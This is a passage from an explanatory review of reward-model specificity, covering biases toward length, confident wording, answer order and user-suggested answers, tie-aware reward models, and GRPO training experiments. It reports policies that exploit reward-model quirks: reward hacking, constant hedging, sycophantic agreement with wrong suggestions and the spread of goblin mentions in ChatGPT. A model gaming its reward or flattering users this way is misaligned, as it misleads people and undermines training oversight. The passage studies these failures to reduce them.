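If the score gaps between equally good answers were random, a policy would have little to exploit. But Fein and colleagues found several patterns in five public reward models, four recent ones and an older one based on the DeBERTa language model.

For **length**, they compared an incorrect solution to a school mathematics problem with two correct ones, a short one averaging 171 words and a long one averaging 477. The older reward model chose the correct solution more often when it was long. Several newer models chose it more often when it was short, and sometimes scored a short incorrect solution above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers and may have overcorrected.

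To test for overconfidence, the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer. When the correct answer had this opening, accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6%. All five reward models also usually scored an incorrect answer higher without the opening, so they rewarded unjustified confidence.

To test the effect of **answer order**, the researchers moved the correct option of a multiple-choice question between positions A and D. Results varied by 2% to 28% depending on the position. This is the cleanest evidence of the three because the order of the options doesn't affect their quality.

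The sycophancy test used only questions that the reward model got right without a suggestion from the user. When the researchers added a wrong suggestion, the reward models favoured the answer that agreed with it in 24% to 63% of cases. These are failures of discriminative ability, since only one answer is correct. But a reward model that favours agreement even when the answer is wrong may well favour it between two good answers too.

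To measure model-specific style, the researchers compared each answer's probability under one language model with its median probability under nine others. An answer that is unusually probable for one model presumably resembles that model's own writing. This measure's correlation with the reward averaged only about 0.1, but for some language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, either positive or negative. The researchers didn't control for quality, so a reward model might score a style higher partly because that language model writes better answers.

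Some of these tendencies are easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues took the average internal activations of a reward model on long answers, subtracted those on short answers, and scaled the result to a direction $p$ of length 1. They then removed this direction from every answer's activations $h$ before the model computed the score:

$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

The same method worked for hedging and answer order. Removing all three directions lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%, so a reward model can lose some irrelevant preferences and still rank answers almost as well. Sycophancy was harder to remove, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or had other drawbacks. The researchers expect model-specific style to be hard to remove this way too.

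The named tendencies probably explain only a small part of the spread in scores. Among 64 answers to the same open-ended prompt, the average absolute correlation between length and score was 0.10, so length explains about 1% of the variation. Much of the rest may reflect real differences in quality, and some may come from uncatalogued quirks that differ from prompt to prompt.

### Reward models that can express a tie

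The standard training method has no label for "equally good", so some researchers have changed the labels or the output of the reward model.

Afsharrad and colleagues train on graded preferences, including a middle level for answers that the annotator finds about equal. The reward model learns thresholds that divide the possible score gaps $g$ into levels. The probability of the middle level is

$$P(\text{about equal}) = \sigma(\zeta_1 - g) - \sigma(\zeta_{-1} - g)$$

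where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ and $\zeta_{-1}$ and $\zeta_1$ are the thresholds on either side of it. With thresholds at −1 and 1, this probability is 46% for two equal scores and 10% for a gap of 3. Other methods set such values by hand. For Llama 2, for example, developers tried demanding an extra gap of 3 for "significantly better" and of 0 for "negligibly better".

Learned thresholds could help developers choose the tolerance for measuring specificity. The first threshold's distance from zero indicates how far apart two answers' scores must be before people tend to call one answer better. But annotators also choose the middle level when they are unsure, so it mixes true ties with differences too hard to judge.

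Viswanathan and colleagues describe these reward models as structurally identical to ones with discrete rewards, which seems too strong. The thresholds apply to gaps between two scores during training, and the reward for a single answer is a continuous number. Unless a developer rounds that reward, a policy trained on it will still respond to differences that fall within the middle level.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that gives each answer a probability for every rating on a fixed scale. Training uses some labels of absolute quality to place answers in the right part of the scale. The paper reports accuracy gains of 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models. Two equally good answers could tie if the reward is the most probable rating. If a developer instead used the probability-weighted average rating, the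 reward would be continuous and exact ties would be rare.

Fang and colleagues give each answer an average quality $r$ and a spread $s$, which represents how much people's opinions of it differ. The probability that people prefer the first of two answers is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right)$$

Comparisons alone can't determine $r$ and $s$, since doubling every $r$ and $s$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The researchers therefore add labels for whether an answer clears a low bar and a high bar. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1. One answer clears them with probability 84% and 50%, which implies an average of 1 and a spread of 1. Another clears them with probability 69% and 50%, which implies an average of 1 and a spread of 2. A vote between the two would split evenly, but opinions of the second answer vary twice as much.

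This design comes closest to distinguishing answers that are equally good from answers people disagree about. But the labels for the two bars came from other reward models or language model judges, so the estimated spread may partly reflect those models' tendencies rather than real disagreement among people. The method improved both reward modelling and the resulting policies on four datasets with split votes.

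The most direct approach is to train on pairs labelled as ties, as the developers of the reward model Crome did in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025). In a Bradley-Terry model, one can represent a tie by counting each answer as the winner with half weight. The loss for a score gap $g$ is then

$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(g) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-g)$$

which is lowest when the gap is zero. A tie thus pulls the two scores together. The method depends on correct tie labels, so it inherits the problems of constructing equal pairs.

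None of these four projects has specificity among its main results. The Crome researchers compared their model with others on reWordBench, which tests whether rankings stay the same when the wording changes. Viswanathan and colleagues note that Afsharrad and colleagues aimed to improve overall accuracy and did not measure oversensitivity separately. The paraphrases in reWordBench could be used to measure specificity directly for any of these reward models. After people had checked that the paraphrased answers were as good as the originals, one would score each answer and its paraphrase with the original prompt and count how often the two scores fall within the tolerance.

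## Do score differences between equally good answers harm training?

A reward model that scores equally good answers differently does no lasting damage if the differences cancel out. It might favour the longer of two answers on one prompt and the shorter on the next, and after thousands of updates the policy would have learned neither preference. Viswanathan and colleagues think the differences add up instead. Several experiments are relevant, but none is conclusive.

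### How much of the signal is unrelated to quality

As in the earlier example with good and bad answers, the reward variance on a prompt is the sum of a part between quality classes, which the policy should learn from, and a part within them, which says nothing about quality:

$$\operatorname{Var}(r) = \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[r\mid q]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(r\mid q)\big]$$

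In the bounded-noise model, the class averages are 0 and 1, and the noise has a variance of 1/12. If a share $p$ of the policy's answers is correct, the total variance is $p(1-p) + 1/12$. The second part is constant, but the first shrinks as the policy improves:

| Share of correct answers | Variance between classes | Variance within classes | Within-class share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.083 | 25% |
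| 90% | 0.090 | 0.083 | 48% |
| 99% | 0.010 | 0.083 | 89% |
| 100% | 0 | 0.083 | 100% |

Every row uses the same reward model, which never ranks an incorrect answer above a correct one. But as the policy improves, a larger share of what it learns from this reward model is irrelevant.

Training groups often contain only correct answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the policy in several of the experiments below, solves 77.3% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark before any further training. If it had the same 77.3% chance of solving every problem, about 13% of groups of eight answers would be entirely correct. The real share must be higher, because some problems are much easier than others.

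### How GRPO enlarges small gaps

If an algorithm only subtracts the group's average score, equally good answers get smaller advantages than answers of mixed quality. In the bounded-noise model, the advantages have a standard deviation of 0.29 when all the answers are correct and 0.58 when half are. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes this difference. Scores of 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03 give advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and so do scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5. The average squared advantage is 1 in every group unless all the scores are equal.

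Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, treat each score as true quality plus noise with variance $\tau^2$. After the division, every prompt has the same total influence on the policy, and noise accounts for a share of

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\operatorname{Var}(q) + \tau^2}$$

When the answers hardly differ in quality, this share is close to 1. They conclude that the division helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when rewards are noisy and close together.

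To test this, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, using a Bradley-Terry reward model, once with the division and once without it. GPT-4o judged the win rates:

| Measure | Before training | GRPO | GRPO without the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, adjusted for length | 31.9% | 48.7% | 52.6% |
| ArenaHard 2.0 win rate, creative writing | 7.1% | 61.1% | 68.1% |
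| Number of distinct answers, NoveltyBench | 5.28 | 2.08 | 2.28 |

Quality and variety improved without the division, although the error ranges of the two ArenaHard results overlap slightly. On math problems with noise-free pass/fail rewards, the division made little difference, as expected under the noise explanation. But dropping the division also changes the size of the updates and gives more weight to prompts with widely spread scores, so the gain may not come entirely from reducing noise from groups of equally good answers.

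The last row of the table shows that training cut the number of distinct answers by more than half, a loss that quality benchmarks don't measure. Dropping the division restored little of that diversity. Raw score gaps may explain part of the remaining loss. Under the KL-penalised objective, the optimal policy keeps the original odds between two answers with equal scores. If one scores 0.1 higher and $\beta$ is 0.05, the odds shift in its favour by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.

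Li and colleagues' remedy, Darling, uses a classifier to find answers that mean the same thing, and multiplies each answer's reward by a measure of how many others in the group differ from it. Darling raised the number of distinct answers to 5.49 and the AlpacaEval win rate to 55.2%, so a policy can gain quality without losing variety. But because Darling adds a reward for variety and leaves the reward model's gaps in place, its success doesn't show that those gaps caused the loss.

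### The "illusory advantage" in image generation

The same problem is visible in the output of image generators trained with GRPO. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the image model FLUX.1-dev with several reward models that score one image at a time. With HPSv2, scores kept rising while the images became badly oversaturated, and quality collapsed at around step 160. With UnifiedReward, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style.

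The researchers blame the deterioration of images during training on what they call an illusory advantage. Images generated from the same prompt look alike and get nearly identical scores, so the group's standard deviation $\sigma_r$ is tiny. The update is scaled by $1/\sigma_r$, so trivial score differences produce large updates. HPSv2's scores were closer together than UnifiedReward's, and images deteriorated sooner when HPSv2 was the reward model.

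Their remedy replaces an image's score with its win rate, the share of the other images in the group that it beats in a direct comparison. To isolate the effect of switching from scores to win rates, they also tried computing win rates from UnifiedReward's existing scores. This greatly reduced the darkening and slightly raised the result on their benchmark for how well images match prompts, from 63.6 to 64.3. With a reward model built to compare pairs, the result rose to 69.5.

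Converting scores to win rates does not create ties. If four images have different scores, their win rates are always 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, even if the images are equally good. GRPO then assigns advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Win rates have a larger variance than the original scores, but GRPO cancels this difference when it divides by the standard deviation. So if illusory advantages were the whole problem, the conversion should not have helped.

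The improvement more likely comes from win rates limiting the influence of outliers. In a group of eight, an image whose score lies far above seven nearly equal ones can get an advantage of up to 2.65. With win rates, the top image never gets more than 1.53. This would protect the policy from a few images that a reward model greatly overrates, which is a different fault from low specificity.

### Do the differences cancel out?

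Suppose the scores of equally good answers vary with a standard deviation of 1, and cautiously worded answers score 0.2 higher on average. In a single group with four cautious and four confident answers, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of 0.71, which is large enough to hide the preference. Averaged over 100 such groups, this noise falls to 0.07, well below the preference of 0.2. A small consistent preference therefore accumulates over many groups as the random differences cancel.

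GRPO also amplifies the effect of a preference for cautious wording as the policy improves. If half the answers are correct and correct ones score 3 points higher, cautious wording raises an answer's advantage by about 0.11. Once all the answers are correct, it raises the advantage by 0.20, because the group's scores are less spread out.

Some score differences are stable on one prompt but aren't part of a pattern across prompts. For example, a reward model may always score "red" above "green" as a colour of the rainbow, without having a broader preference that matters on other prompts. Training would then make the policy answer "red" more often without teaching it a general habit, so the harm would be a loss of variety on that prompt.

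The score gaps in public reward models appear mostly stable, since averaging over dropout passes did not improve specificity. The tendencies that Fein and colleagues measured, such as preferences about length and confident wording, are also consistent across prompts. These tendencies explain only a small part of the spread in scores, but as the example shows, that can be enough to harm training.

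### Discounting fragile advantages

If a slight change to the reward model would turn an answer's advantage from positive to negative, the advantage is a poor reason to reinforce the answer. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, build a training method on this idea. The last layer of a reward model computes the score from a list of numbers, $h$, that represents the answer. For each answer, they calculate the smallest change to that layer's weights that would flip the sign of the advantage $A_j$:

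$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h\rVert}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the group's average representation. The method multiplies each advantage by $1 - \varepsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the size of change to guard against. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and an answer's representation lies 2 units from the average. An advantage of 0.5 gives $\Delta_j = 0.25$ and a multiplier of 0.6, reducing it to 0.3. An advantage of 0.1 gives a multiplier of −1, so training pushes the answer in the opposite direction.

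The method needs no extra reward models and adds almost nothing to the training time. Ono and colleagues compared it with Dr.GRPO, a version of GRPO that omits the division by the standard deviation. The table gives win rates against reference answers written by people, as judged by a stronger model:

| Task and policy | Before reinforcement learning | Dr.GRPO | Fragile advantages discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
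| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% |

On the instruction task, Dr.GRPO made both policies worse, so dropping the division alone does not prevent reward hacking. Discounting fragile advantages helped in five of the six settings, and helped most with Pythia 1B, whose reward model was small. With discounting, that reward model stayed around 60% accurate on the policy's answers during training, while under Dr.GRPO its accuracy fell towards 50%. Both methods collapsed when the KL penalty was very weak. The researchers chose each method's settings using the same win rate they report, which makes all the methods look better than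 they are.

These results suggest that small, unreliable advantages do harm, but they don't show that the harm comes from equally good answers. The smaller experiments used a stronger model's scores as the measure of true quality, and because those scores are continuous, almost none of the answers were tied. The method also handles true ties badly. Two equally good answers should both get an advantage of zero, but the method reverses small advantages instead of removing them. With the numbers above, it changes an advantage of 0.001 to about −0.2.

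### Teaching a reward model to like hedging

Viswanathan and colleagues tested the effect of an irrelevant preference by building one into a reward model. From the confident and hedged answers to checkable prompts described earlier, all written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they made two kinds of preference pairs:

- **Correctness pairs** match a correct answer with an incorrect one in the same style, and the correct one wins.
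- **Hedging pairs** match a confident answer with a hedged one when both are correct or both are incorrect, and the hedged one wins.

One reward model was trained on 90% correctness pairs and 10% hedging pairs, and another on an 80–20 mixture. Both models may favour hedging more strongly than these percentages suggest, because the hedging labels never contradict one another and words like "possibly" are easier to detect than a broken instruction. Bradley-Terry training also keeps widening the score gap in every pair, so even a small share of hedging pairs can produce a strong preference.

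Policies trained on the unmodified scores first got better at following instructions and then got worse. With the 80–20 reward model, they eventually hedged constantly. When asked a riddle about something that is easy to get into but hard to get out of, one such policy repeated "possibly" throughout its answer by step 112 and no longer settled on a solution. A policy trained on clustered rewards answered that it was a casino at both step 64 and step 112. Across the test prompts, clustering reduced hedging and preserved correctness. With the 90–10 reward model, training on the unmodified scores still reduced correctness somewhat, but the policy did not hedge as heavily.

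Clipping worked well with the 90–10 reward model and disastrously with the 80–20 one. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that clipping can sacrifice the main goal when the irrelevant preference carries more weight. A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose a group has one correct hedged answer, one incorrect confident answer, and several of each of the other two kinds. Clipping moves the highest and lowest scores to the next score inward:

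| Value of each feature | Correct, hedged | Correct, confident | Incorrect, hedged | Incorrect, confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness 3, hedging 1 | 4 → 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 → 1 |
| Correctness 1, hedging 3 | 4 → 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 → 1 |

In the top row, clipping leaves only the reward for correctness. In the bottom row, it leaves only the reward for hedging.

Clustering could cause the same problem in this example, because merging scores no more than 1 point apart would produce the same groups as clipping. Clustering removes small gaps whatever their cause, so it protects the policy when irrelevant preferences are weaker than the preference for quality, but it could make matters worse when they are stronger.

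The experiment is good evidence that a consistent preference between equally good answers can ruin a policy. But the researchers deliberately introduced a uniform preference, so we can't infer from their result how much the messier preferences of public reward models harm training.

### The goblin case

Viswanathan and colleagues cite ChatGPT's mentions of goblins as an example of a reward model learning a harmful preference along with useful ones. OpenAI's account shows how far such a preference can spread. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, a rate per answer about 78 times as high as in other answers. During training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it, although the reward applied only with it.

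OpenAI thinks a feedback loop strengthened the habit. The reward made such words more common in the model's answers, and some of those answers then became training examples for later models. The examples used for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and investigators found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics too. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than its predecessor did. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data.

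We can only conjecture that this was oversensitivity, because OpenAI compared the rewards of answers to the same problem with and without the creature words but did not report whether those answers were otherwise equally good, or how large the gaps were. The reward was also supposed to favour playful language, so mentioning a goblin may have made an answer better by the developers' standard. In that case the standard was at fault, and even a reward model with perfect specificity under it would have encouraged goblins.

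### Training on clustered rewards

In their main experiment, Viswanathan and colleagues used the same four public reward models as in the Ties measurements, without adding any preference of their own. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on 60,000 prompts, half with checkable answers and half from real chatbot conversations. The reward models scored all the answers, including those that a program could have checked. The researchers tested each reward model with and without clustering, at two strengths of the KL penalty, and ran each combination three times, with groups of eight answers.

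The researchers then tested the policies on GSM8K, on the harder mathematics benchmark MATH, and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions. Of the 24 comparisons between clustered and unmodified rewards, they count 10 as significant improvements, 14 as no clear change and none as a loss.

The MATH results show what lies behind these counts. Before training, the policy solved 47.2% of the problems. The table gives the average of three runs and their standard deviation:

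| Reward model | KL penalty $\beta$ | Unmodified | Clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 0.01 | 48.0 ± 1.3% | 49.6 ± 0.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 0.01 | 50.1 ± 1.6% | 47.8 ± 1.5% |
| GRM | 0.01 | 39.5 ± 0.9% | 45.9 ± 1.4% |
| ArmoRM | 0.01 | 19.1 ± 27.0% | 38.0 ± 2.3% |
| Skywork V1 | 0.05 | 51.9 ± 0.3% | 52.6 ± 0.4% |
| Skywork V2 | 0.05 | 51.6 ± 0.8% | 33.4 ± 28.3% |
| GRM | 0.05 | 48.5 ± 0.3% | 49.0 ± 0.5% |
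| ArmoRM | 0.05 | 20.8 ± 16.8% | 45.1 ± 1.5% |

Clustering raised the average in six of the eight rows, mostly by limiting the damage that training did. The largest gains came with ArmoRM, whose unmodified scores produced very poor policies. In three of those six rows, the policy trained on clustered scores was still worse at mathematics than the untrained one. For GRM with the weak penalty, for example, the policy lost 7.7 points when trained on unmodified scores and 1.3 when trained on clustered ones.

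The researchers appear to treat a difference as statistically significant when the two results' one-standard-deviation ranges don't overlap. With three normally distributed runs on each side, this happens about 8% of the time even if clustering has no effect, and half of those differences would be improvements. Chance alone would produce about one improvement in 24 comparisons, so ten improvements and no losses are unlikely to be accidental. However, the comparisons aren't independent, because the same policies were scored on all three tests.

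The criterion also misses losses when the results vary widely. With the strong KL penalty and Skywork V2, clustering lowered the MATH average by 18.2 points, but this counts as no clear change because the standard deviation is large. One of the three runs failed because the policy answered the worked examples in its prompt instead of the problem. The published figures are consistent with two runs scoring about 50% and one about 1%. Viswanathan and colleagues note that policies trained on unmodified scores failed in the same way, so clustering may not be the cause. But even the two successful runs were probably no better than the runs without clustering.

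ArmoRM's unmodified scores with the weak penalty gave equally uneven results. The three runs averaged 19.1% with a standard deviation of 27.0, so one of them must have solved about half the problems or more, well above the clustered runs' average of 38.0%. Clustering made results more predictable and raised the average, but it did not produce the best single policy.

Clustering raised specificity on the Ties subset most for GRM and ArmoRM, and their policies also gained more on MATH than those of the two Skywork models. Skywork V2 gained the least on both. One would expect this pattern if specificity mattered. But GRM and ArmoRM also had the worst policies to begin with, which left the most room for improvement, and four reward models are too few to separate the two explanations.

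Clustering may help simply because it makes the policy change less. When it puts all eight answers in one group, GRPO gets no learning signal from that prompt. A stronger KL penalty also limits how much the policy changes. For GRM, raising $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.05 improved the MATH result by 9.0 points, compared with 6.4 for clustering. For Skywork V1, the stronger penalty gave a gain of 3.9 points and clustering 1.6. With ArmoRM the stronger penalty hardly helped, so smaller policy changes can't explain clustering's whole benefit.

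Specificity measures how many pairs of equally good answers tie, but GRPO rescales any score differences that remain. When Skywork V1 scores the four correct Wimbledon answers from the earlier example, GRPO gives the lowest-scoring one, Juan Sebastián Cabal, an advantage of −1.52. After clustering, the other three answers tie and Cabal's advantage becomes −1.73, so training penalizes a correct answer more than before, even though half the pairs now tie. In a group of equally good answers, clustering removes the unwanted signal completely only if every answer ties.

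Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment used only one starting model and one training algorithm, GRPO. The choice of algorithm matters especially because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which magnifies small gaps. Li and colleagues improved their results just by dropping that division, which requires no extra computation, whereas clustering slows training. Comparing clustered rewards with unmodified scores under GRPO without the division would show how much clustering adds. Viswanathan and colleagues also warn that whole-number rewards could slow learning and lower the best result a policy can reach.

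### An experiment that would isolate specificity

Clustering gives some equally good answers the same score, but it also does this to some unequal answers, changes the gaps between the remaining scores and removes some prompts from training. To test specificity alone, researchers would need to change only the score gaps between equally good answers.

They could do this on prompts with checkable answers by replacing each answer's score with the average score of the equally correct answers in its group. For example, if two correct answers score 5 and 3 and two incorrect ones score 2 and 0, the new rewards would be 4, 4, 1 and 1. The average gap between correct and incorrect answers stays at 3, while specificity rises to 100%. If a policy trained on these rewards did no better than one trained on the original scores, the gaps between equally good answers would not be harming training. The training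 algorithm should omit GRPO's division, which would enlarge the remaining gap. They should also compare the policies at the same KL divergence from the starting model, so that a policy doesn't look better merely because it has changed less.

Another experiment could test which score differences between equally good answers harm training. Starting from a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, researchers could add small differences of equal size in three ways: at random each time the reward model scores an answer, at random but fixed for each answer, or according to a feature such as hedging. If the differences are too small to rank an incorrect answer above a correct one, all three reward models have perfect discriminative ability, and researchers can set the differences so that specificity is also the same. If only the preference for hedging lowered the policy's quality,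 specificity would not separate harmful differences from harmless ones, and developers would do better to test whether the differences depend on features of the answers.
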